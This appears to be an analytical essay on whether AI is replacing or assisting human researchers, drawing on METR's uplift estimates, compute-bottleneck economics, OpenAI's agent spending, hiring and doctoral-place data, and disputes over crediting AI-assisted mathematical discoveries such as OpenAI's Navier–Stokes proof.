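This result hardly depends on how well coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers with fast coding tools will shift their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for the amount of code to have risen eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a fivefold coding speedup can explain the same rise, and the uplift is 2.9. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate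 is about 2.5.

Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power held constant, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and 2.5 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. On these estimates, producing eight times as much code makes research less than twice as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take a labour uplift of about 3.5.

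Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion, and there are good reasons to think even 2.5 is too high. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, although the uncertainty was large. The same ratio at Anthropic would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7, the labour uplift is 1.6, and research is only 1.3 times as fast.

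Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times within two quarters. This answers the first objection well but not the second, since people have more reason to write code they don't need when code takes less effort to write. Kwa's method also assumes that employees divide their time to get the most research done. But some may write more code because it has become more fun, and some of the code goes into products that Anthropic sells, which may not help its research.

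To reduce the uncertainty with little effort, Anthropic could take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every line the programs don't need, and compare how much is left. Reviewers could then judge how much of the remaining code contributed to a research result.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But in Kwa's basic model, output falls to zero if nobody does that other work. The calculation therefore assumes that people are essential, so it isn't evidence that they are.

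### Computing power as a rival bottleneck

AI can write the code for an experiment in an afternoon, but researchers may then wait weeks for the chips to run it. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. It reported that its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

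*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power needed to run experiments, to train the final model, and to run AI agents. A shortage for any of these uses, or a shortage of data, could slow progress. A company that runs more agents may have less computing power left for the experiments those agents design.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can make up for a lack of computing power. With more labour, a company can plan its experiments more carefully, find bugs before they waste a run, or learn more from small tests. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

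Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the speed of research, *L* is the total labour of people and AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% more chips per unit of labour. At σ = 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

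Suppose AI raises labour tenfold and the company gets no new chips. If σ = 2, labour and chips substitute easily for each other. Then ρ is 0.5, and research runs at (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 4.3 times its earlier speed. If σ = 0.5, they don't substitute easily. Then ρ is −1, and research runs at 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8 times its earlier speed.

| | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) | Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) |
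|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times the labour | 30 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited labour | No limit | 2 |
| 10 times the labour and twice the chips | 5.2 | 3.3 |

In the second case, going from ten to a hundred times the labour adds almost nothing, while doubling the chips adds 83%. A company in this position might have superb AI researchers and still progress only slightly faster.

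A shortage of chips can also make it look as if AI has replaced people. If a laboratory's chips are always busy and its researchers have a long queue of good experiments, losing a tenth of the researchers may not slow it down. But if all of them left, nobody would refill the queue, and the laboratory would eventually stop. A test of whether progress depends on the number of researchers should therefore include cases where there are chips to spare, and large cuts in staff as well as small ones.

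Researchers don't know the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports the first estimate for leading AI companies, but two versions of its model gave opposite results. In the basic version, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. In the version that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, σ was about 0, meaning almost no substitution was possible.

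An invented example shows how the same history can give two different values of σ. Suppose that computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company responds by using 50 times as much of it per researcher. That is a strong response to the price, with σ = ln 50/ln 10 ≈ 1.7. But suppose that a useful experiment also needs 50 times as much computing power. Each experiment then costs five times as much relative to a researcher's pay, and each researcher runs the same number as before. If we measure experiments instead of chips, the company hasn't substituted at all, and σ is 0.

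The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on computing power and wages were limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

METR's assessment gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity σ is close to 0. If σ were close to 0 and chips were the bottleneck, AI labour could hardly have sped up progress at Anthropic. But METR ruled out faster growth in computing power only for training. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, σ could still be low despite the acceleration.

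### Will AI remove the bottlenecks?

People who expect humans to stay central usually argue that research is only as fast as its slowest part. Agrawal and colleagues expect that part to be judgement. They also cite a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation eventually makes the economy grow faster, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40, because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else. The model describes the whole economy, much of which involves physical work, so it's a poor guide to how quickly a software company could change. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI development is still a very human problem, driven more by competition between companies than by technical capacity.

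Those who expect AI to remove the bottlenecks reply that it will eventually be able to do the slowest part too. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that once AI can do all the work, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Better AI would then do more research, which would make AI better still. Progress would keep accelerating only if this feedback outpaced the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

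The two sides partly disagree about what it means for AI to improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI gets more research done with the same computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the bottleneck formula, only the second effect raises the ceiling that human work puts on the speed of research. Evidence that AI is taking over tasks that used to need people therefore counts against the bottleneck view, but cheaper and faster AI alone does not. The paper's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether chips would then become the limit.

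Recent evidence weighs somewhat against predictions of tight limits. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked as carefully for a shortage of good human judgement as for a shortage of chips.

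A company could run a trial to test whether AI is taking over what its researchers contribute and whether computing power is limiting their work. It could randomly give some research teams more people, some more chips and some both, and repeat this with each new generation of AI. If extra people made less and less difference, even to teams with plenty of chips, AI would be taking over what people contribute. If extra people made a difference only when they came with extra chips, the limit would be computing power, and the company would still need its researchers.

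## Reading headcount, hiring, pay and spending

Few companies will run a trial like that, but all of them decide every month whom to hire and what to buy. A company that keeps recruiting researchers at rising pay presumably thinks it needs them.

If AI assists researchers, each one achieves more, so employers will usually pay them more or hire more of them. If AI replaces them, employers can leave posts empty, spend the money on computing and still get as much research as before. Pay for new recruits should then fall towards the cost of having AI do the same work.

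### Why one series can mislead

Cheaper research can raise or lower the number of researchers, even when every project still needs people. If AI makes each researcher *u* times as productive and the price of research falls to 1/*u*, buyers will want *u*^ε times as much research. Here ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly they respond to the price. The number of researchers changes by a factor of

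N = u^ε / u = u^(ε − 1)

The table shows what happens when AI doubles productivity (*u* = 2), ignoring the cost of the AI itself.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Research done | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

AI is assisting in all three rows, because research would stop without people. Yet in the top row, employers cut 29% of their researchers while output rises 41%, which most observers would call replacement. In the bottom row, AI creates research jobs. Employment can keep growing for a long time as AI improves, as it did for radiologists.

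A budget cut can look even more like replacement. Suppose a laboratory of eight people loses a quarter of its funding. Two people leave, and the six who stay hand some of the missing work to AI because it is cheap. Headcount has fallen and spending on AI has risen, just as they would if AI had made two people unnecessary. The laboratory's output distinguishes the two cases, but a shortage of good papers may take two years to become visible.

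Average pay can mislead too. If a company employs 50 junior researchers at $100,000 and 50 senior ones at $300,000, the average is $200,000. If 40 of the junior researchers leave, the average rises to about $267,000 without anybody getting a raise. The pay offered for the same kind of job is a better measure, and it changes faster than the pay of existing staff, whose contracts rarely allow cuts.

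### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day, and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000 a day. The Rundown AI reports a median of $2,400 a day for October, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. These figures are at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to use OpenAI's models.

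The median understates the total bill because a minority of researchers account for much of the use. In August, the top 10% used at least $7,000 each and the next 40% at least $600 each, so the average was at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.

Growth was uneven. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, read OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $50 in April and $150 in June, then little change until a steep climb to about $600 in late August. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent pace with breakpoint fits, which identify when a trend changed speed and estimate a separate growth rate for each period. The October figure of $2,400 is consistent with monthly doubling, since it is two doublings above the $600 of about two months earlier.

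This pace can't last. Another year of it would multiply $2,400 by 2¹², giving almost $10 million per researcher per day. Forecasters using the series should therefore model when the growth slows rather than extrapolate to the date when agents cost more than people, though that date may be very close.

### Comparing an agent bill with a salary

OpenAI researchers' pay varies widely, so the next table uses three assumed yearly costs per researcher, each including shares and benefits. It also uses an assumed 240 working days a year.

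| Yearly cost of a researcher | Cost per working day | Agents at $600 a day | Agents at $2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,083 | 29% of that cost | 115% |
| $1 million | $4,167 | 14% | 58% |
| $2 million | $8,333 | 7% | 29% |

If the median researcher costs $1 million, the cost of agents rose from about a seventh of that to more than half in two months. OpenAI evidently thinks agents are worth having, but it would have no special meaning if they came to cost more than the researcher. A microscope can cost more per day than the scientist who uses it, and it still produces nothing unless someone puts a sample in it.

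We can also estimate the cost of the trade in OpenAI's survey, which gives up 40% of a team's headcount for access to frontier agents. In a team of ten, at $1 million each, losing four people saves about $16,700 a day. Agents for the other six cost $14,400 a day at the October rate of use and list prices, so the trade would roughly pay for itself. That gives a company a reason to slow its hiring. But if it can raise the money, it has a better reason to buy more agents and keep everyone, because ten people with agents should achieve more than six.

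The result depends heavily on the list price, which may be far from what the agents cost OpenAI. The Rundown AI notes that the August figures don't show what the company pays internally. If running the models costs OpenAI 30% of the list price, the October figure falls from $2,400 to $720. However, if chips are scarce and outside customers would have bought the same computing power, the list price is close to the true cost, because OpenAI gives up $2,400 in sales when a researcher uses that much.

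Spending also depends on the speed setting. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes about 100 agents that cost $1.3 million a month at a fast setting and would have cost $300,000 at a slower one. That 4.3-fold difference is slightly larger than the whole rise at OpenAI between August and October. There is no sign that a change of settings caused the rise, but anyone using these dollar figures to measure work done would want to rule it out. The price of agents also varies with how they are sold. OpenAI let subscribers run agents through Codex for $23 a month, while The Next Web reports that Anthropic blocked similar use on its subscriptions because it considered the flat rate unsustainable.

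OpenAI could remove most of these problems by reporting agent use at constant prices and a constant speed, along with its actual cost to the company. It should also report separate figures for scientists and engineers, because its "researchers" include project managers and support staff.

### Computing's share of research spending

Agents are only one of the things AI companies buy computing power for. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the whole, which they call the capital share of research spending:

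Capital share = 100 × (computing costs for R&D) / (total R&D spending)

The total includes labour, computing and other costs. The share should rise if AI takes over people's work, but it also rises for other reasons. This invented company is an example, with yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| What happens | Researchers' pay | Agents | Experiments and training | Capital share | Agents as a share of pay plus agents |
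|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 20 | 780 | 80% | 9% |
| Larger training runs | 200 | 20 | 2,380 | 92% | 9% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 100 | 80 | 780 | 90% | 44% |
| Everyone stays and uses more agents | 200 | 160 | 780 | 82% | 44% |

Larger training runs raise the capital share more than replacing half the staff does. The last column leaves out training and experiments, so larger training runs don't affect it, but it shows 44% both for a company that halved its staff and for one that kept everybody. Telling these two apart also requires the total paid to researchers.

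Leading AI companies spend so much on computing that the capital share can't rise much further. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of this spending serves customers, so these figures aren't capital shares. But Anthropic's quarterly figure implies about $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research and the company had 2,000 researchers at $1 million each, computing would make up 91% of the combined cost of computing and researchers. Dismissing half the researchers would raise that share to only 95%.

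The capital share at AI companies was probably high before agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving users or training the final models. Because people designed those experiments, a high capital share at an AI company is weak evidence that AI is replacing scientists, as it would be at a particle accelerator.

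Spending can also stay level while the research it pays for changes. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, security restrictions in August 2026 cut the computing power allocated to its Astra-class models by 59% within a week. Its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the cut. A company that has already paid for chips will use them, even if the new work is less valuable.

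But efficiency gains could keep a company's capital share flat even as automation advanced. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 80% more agent work, so a company could give agents that much more to do without increasing the computing power it uses for them.

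Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with data on how companies divide their computing power. If a company devoted more of it to agents used internally, relative to those its customers use, that would be better evidence of automation than growth in both. They also mention a "network-adjusted" capital share, which measures how far a process could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. That measure is too strict for judging whether AI is replacing scientists, because AI could replace every researcher at a company that still depended on people to build its chips.

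### Hiring and pay at AI companies

Public data on researchers' jobs at these companies is patchy. Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team and seniority and leaving out staff who build products, sell them or work in support roles. If a company hires thousands of salespeople, its total headcount may rise even as its research staff shrinks.

The available evidence suggests that the companies still want experienced researchers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. OpenAI was recruiting at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July. The Information reported that young researchers queued at OpenAI's booth to meet its staff.

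Pay for the most sought-after researchers was already very high by mid-2025, when the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. We would expect such offers if better tools and more chips made a good researcher's decisions more valuable. But this offer is weak evidence about the typical researcher, and it predates the agents of 2026. High pay also doesn't guarantee future demand, because researchers can be most valuable shortly before AI replaces them, as the bottleneck arithmetic showed.

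The outlook for beginners was worse. The Information reported that OpenAI would probably have few internships for people. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

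These statements come from a company that sells the model, but reducing internships just to advertise it would hurt the company. They suggest that AI was replacing interns at many of their tasks. But companies also use internships to find and train people who could be senior researchers five years later, and a model that does interns' tasks doesn't replace that source of staff. If OpenAI still cut its internships, it may expect to need fewer senior researchers by then, or to hire them from universities and competitors.

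Outsiders can track some of this through job advertisements. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,604 postings by Chinese AI laboratories. Advertisements appear earlier than official statistics and describe the skills an employer wants, so they could show a shift from hiring people who write code to hiring people who direct agents. They are less useful for counting jobs, since one advertisement may cover several posts or a post that the company never fills.

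### Doctoral places and funding cuts

Places for young researchers in academic science fell in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The United States National Science Foundation offered 1,000 new graduate research fellowships in April, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June. The Harvard Crimson reported in October that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would cut doctoral admissions in science by more than 75% for the next two years. The university faced uncertain federal funding and a higher tax on its endowment.

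The timing supports the financial explanation, because the cuts of 2025 came before most of the rise in acknowledged AI use. In Epoch AI's analysis of mathematics preprints, 4% acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% acknowledged using a large language model. Actual use is probably higher, since authors may use AI without mentioning it. But AI can't have replaced mathematics students who had hardly started using it. Universities might have cut places because they expected AI to improve, but neither the fellowships nor Harvard's finances require that explanation.

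From 2026 onwards, the effects of AI will be harder to separate from those of the cuts, because AI use is rising while the effects of the cuts continue. One way to separate them is to compare fields that share a funder but differ in how much of their work AI can do. The percentages below are invented.

| Change in doctoral places | Country that cut funding | Country that kept funding |
|---|---|---|
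| Computational biology | −30% | −6% |
| Laboratory biology | −25% | −2% |
| Difference | −5 points | −4 points |

Comparing computational biology with laboratory biology in the country with the cuts shows that AI likely accounts for about five percentage points of the 30% fall. The estimate is similar in the second country, which had no cuts. A researcher who looked only at computational biology in the first country might blame AI for the whole fall. The method fails if a funder deliberately protects one field, so the researcher should check how the funder divided its budget.

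The number of postdoctoral posts will probably change later than the number of doctoral places, because many posts depend on grants that last several years. Official counts of both are also published after a long delay. A forecaster who wants an early sign would do better to track advertisements for postdoctoral posts and the number of doctoral places that departments offer each spring.

Universities have less financial reason than AI companies to replace junior researchers. If a doctoral student costs a laboratory $90,000 a year, including tuition, that is $375 per working day. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost more than six times as much in October, at list prices, so a professor couldn't pay for the equivalent by cutting a student position. Most academics use far less AI than that, and a few dollars' worth may be enough for a task that used to take a student a week. But universities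 also admit doctoral students to teach them, and may keep doing so after the students' research labour has lost its value.

Research assistants have fewer such protections. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes an experiment by Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, who asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on universal voting by mail. With little prompting, it gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to check everything by hand, who found several errors, including missing data.

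AI did work here that a research assistant would normally do, but it also created a paid job. Hall told Axios that nobody ever updates papers like this, so without AI there would probably have been nothing for the student to check. Whether AI increases demand for assistants will depend on how many such projects it makes worthwhile and how long its work will continue to need checking. The checking could end quickly if agents stop making mistakes or professors stop looking for them.

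### Whether junior posts shrink first

The largest study of agents and hiring, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), finds an effect concentrated below senior level. It combines the text of 34.8 million American job postings by public companies with data on about two quadrillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process). It estimates each company's exposure to agents by measuring how closely the company's share price moved with total agent use from week to week.

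Companies whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which greatly expanded what agents could do, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was statistically insignificant for senior ones. Exposure to AI in general had no significant relation to hiring once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents.

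That last result is a reason to take the finding seriously, since a general decline in technology companies should have shown up in both measures. But share prices reflect investors' opinions as well as companies' use of AI. If investors sell a company's shares because they expect agents to harm it, the company may have less money and stop hiring before any agent has done its employees' work. The tokens come from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, and make up about 2% of the world's AI use. The study covers all kinds of jobs at public companies and leaves out universities, so it can't show what is happening to scientists.

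The findings on young workers are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November report by the news site Head Topics.

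The French results are easy to reconcile. If an employer has 1,000 staff, 100 of them junior, and a fifth of the juniors leave or are promoted each year, it must hire 20 a year to keep the number of juniors steady. If it hires only 15, junior hiring falls by 25%, the number of juniors by 5%, and total headcount by about 0.5%, or less if some of the 20 were promoted. Such a small change in total headcount is hard to detect. If the employer kept hiring 15 a year, it would have about 85 juniors after four years, so the effect on employment would gradually become easier to detect.

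The Canadian result shows why hiring in exposed jobs needs to be compared with hiring in other jobs. If youth hiring has dropped by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in others, something besides AI, such as a weak economy, probably explains most of the fall. Looking only at exposed jobs would make the whole 20% look like an effect of AI. The Stanford study already compares young workers with their peers, so a general slump can't easily explain its result. Something else that affected the exposed jobs still could, such as technology companies hiring too many people a few years earlier. The countries may also differ in how quickly employers adopted AI and how easily they can dismiss older staff.

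For science, the most useful study would track how many of each year's doctoral graduates have a research job two years later, and compare the results by field and by how much of the field's work AI can do. If AI is reducing the number of junior posts, new graduates in fields where AI can do more of the work should do worse than earlier graduates did, while established researchers in those fields keep their jobs. A funding cut would also hurt new graduates most, so this study needs the same comparison between fields and countries as the one on doctoral places.

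### Which combinations point where

A single funding cut can reduce headcount, hold down pay and raise the share of money that goes to AI, so counting the series that point towards replacement can overstate the evidence for it. If each of these changes is twice as likely under replacement as under assistance, three independent changes would multiply the odds of replacement by eight. If the same cut caused all three, together they provide little more evidence than one of them would, and perhaps none.

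It is better to read the series together with a measure of research output.

| Research hours worked by people | Pay for new recruits | Spending on agents | Research output | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | Rises | Rises | Assistance |
| Fall among juniors, hold among seniors | Falls for juniors, rises for seniors | Rises | Rises | AI replaces junior work and assists senior researchers |
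| Fall at every level, year after year | Falls | Rises | Holds or rises | Replacement, or assistance with weak demand for research |
| Fall | Falls | Rises a little | Falls | Budget cuts |
| Hold | Holds | Holds, while spending on training rises | Rises | More computing power |
| Hold | Holds | Rises | Rises | Undecided |

The third row is ambiguous because employment also depends on the elasticity of demand. When demand is weak, people can lose their jobs even though research still depends on them. To tell whether AI replaced them, one can compare groups that had the same tools and budget but lost people at different rates. If output held up as well in the groups that lost people faster, AI had replaced the people who left.

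A company's accounts will probably often leave it unclear whether AI is replacing its researchers or assisting them. A company may keep researchers it no longer needs because it fears losing them to a competitor or isn't sure its AI agents will keep working as well. Its accounts would look the same as those of a company that still needs its researchers. Tests that remove people, such as a two-week shutdown in which the agents keep running, could distinguish the two.

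OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 seems closest to a company where AI replaces junior work and assists senior researchers. Its spending on agents quadrupled in two months and it expected to offer few internships, but it was still recruiting. The evidence on juniors is weak because it comes mostly from a reporter's conversation at a conference, and there is no published series for researchers' pay or hours. Replacement would become the better explanation if OpenAI also stopped hiring experienced researchers for a year while it had plenty of money, and its models kept improving as fast without a larger increase in computing power.

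## Deciding who made a discovery

Finding out whose ideas led to a company's results requires looking at individual discoveries, because the company's accounts don't show this. In 2026, AI developers credited their systems with solving famous mathematical problems and finding a new enzyme system. These are cases of assistance if people supplied the idea or rescued the project halfway through.

Who deserves credit for a discovery is a separate question from whether the work needed people, because scientists credit whoever was first. An AI system that independently finds what a biologist found a month earlier deserves no credit, but it has shown that it can do that biologist's work.

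### Six questions to ask

| Question | Answer that suggests assistance | Answer that suggests replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People picked one that suited AI | AI picked it, and specialists agree that it mattered |
| Who supplied the key idea? | A person working on the project, or somebody's unpublished work | AI, from published work |
| How many attempts failed? | Many, and people had to sort through them | Few, or a computer discarded the failures |
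| Who steered? | People redirected AI when it got stuck | AI changed course by itself |
| Who checked the result? | Specialists found and repaired errors | Computers found all the errors |
| Who can explain it? | Only specialists could make it usable | AI explained it well enough for others to build on |

It can be hard to find out who made a discovery. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, but it published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much people steered the others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried.

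The number of problems limits how much people could plausibly have steered the AI. Spending a day on each of the 4,000 would have taken one mathematician about 17 years of work. But the most important results may have involved more steering than average. OpenAI says that its standard procedure didn't produce the best-known one, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

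Failed attempts matter most when people have to identify them. If a share *p* of AI's answers is right and an expert needs *c* days to check each one, each correct result takes *c*/*p* days of expert time. At one day per answer and 5% correct, that is 20 days. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a project in which Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, attempted 700 open problems and solved four by itself. AI did the first round of checking, but human experts had to judge whether the remaining answers were correct and new, so "by itself" describes only how Aletheia found the four solutions.

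The key idea is often the hardest part to trace. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer's example shows that AI still benefits from mathematicians' past work, but this doesn't count as human help with the project, because all mathematicians build on published work. Nobody knows how long AI would keep finding solutions if people stopped inventing techniques.

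### Scales for AI's part in a result

*Towards autonomous mathematics research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes grading each result on autonomy and mathematical significance. Autonomy has three levels: mainly human work, a collaboration to which both sides made essential contributions, and essentially autonomous work by AI. Significance runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough, with publishable research at 2.

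Two grades are better than one because autonomy doesn't measure value. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that an AI system could choose its own questions and make discoveries that people already know or don't care about. Such a system would be more autonomous than Aletheia but much less useful.

Other scales define their top level differently.

| Scale | Top level | What people still do at that level |
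|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's autonomy grade | Essentially autonomous | Nothing essential to the mathematics, though they may set the problem |
| *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) | AI as research associate | Bring the idea, steer, verify and decide what to publish |
| *ZGCM-1* (2026) | Full autonomy | No routine direction, since AI also sets the objectives |
| Epoch AI's label for open problems | Solved by AI | Anything except supply the core ideas |

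The same project could rank at the top of one scale and in the middle of another. Aletheia worked out constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, but researchers had given it that task. *ZGCM-1*, whose scale is for AI research and development, would put such work at the fourth of its five levels, where AI works independently towards goals that people have set. The ZGCM-1 developers rated their own tasks between the second and fourth levels.

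Epoch AI maintains a list of unsolved problems and labels those that get solved as solved by AI or by humans. In August 2026, it provisionally gave the AI label to a problem for which a team of three people and Claude had found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. It also ruled that month on a problem about a symmetry group called M23, where one of the people involved said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved by humans because it reserved the AI label for cases where AI had clearly supplied the core ideas.

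In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It recommends counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories. A collaboration like the one on M23, which would count as a human solution under the old rule, could therefore count as an AI solution under the new advice.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

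The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar Millennium Prize for deciding whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* gave a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official rules allow.

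OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On 1 September, they heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave every official version of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups of agents, and also tried some easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of these, the blowup question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

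The staff then chose Navier–Stokes as the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches and used another AI tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a better version of the model. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Another model needed 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

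The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Most of the rest were on problems for which OpenAI announced no solution.

OpenAI describes people steering the agents a lot, but no step at which a person supplied mathematics. If that account is complete, AI replaced specialists in fluid equations on this problem, but not the managers who decided which problems the agents worked on. The managers' key decision was to concentrate on the problem closest to one the agents had just solved. A program could follow that rule, so another AI system might have managed the project nearly as well, though nobody has tested this.

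Whether the account is complete is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI models on a closely related problem in their spare time. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours after the two announced their own results. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's staff first told him the model had simply been given the problem statement, and that the team's larger role emerged only during a call.

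Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown on 15 August that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Live Science reports that Buckmaster considered it a "red flag" that OpenAI's proof also used a force, because almost nobody else was working that way. But two of the official versions of the problem include a force, and OpenAI had given its agents all the versions, so a model that tried them all could have arrived at this approach without a tip. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no force.

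The pair had used OpenAI's products for their drafts, so their ideas could have reached the model through its training data. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a denial that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could have had any influence. OpenAI is more cautious in its announcement. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Both statements can be true if the data came from before those two months. Such data couldn't have included the August breakthrough, but it could have included drafts that revealed the pair's approach.

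*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests training a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. This test would help in such cases because a model trained only on data from before the pair began their project couldn't have learned the approach from them.

A rumour can contribute to a discovery even if it has no mathematical content. From the rumour, OpenAI learned that these problems were now within reach, and so where to spend its money. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a passage quoted by Willison, warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour is enough to trigger a huge AI effort.

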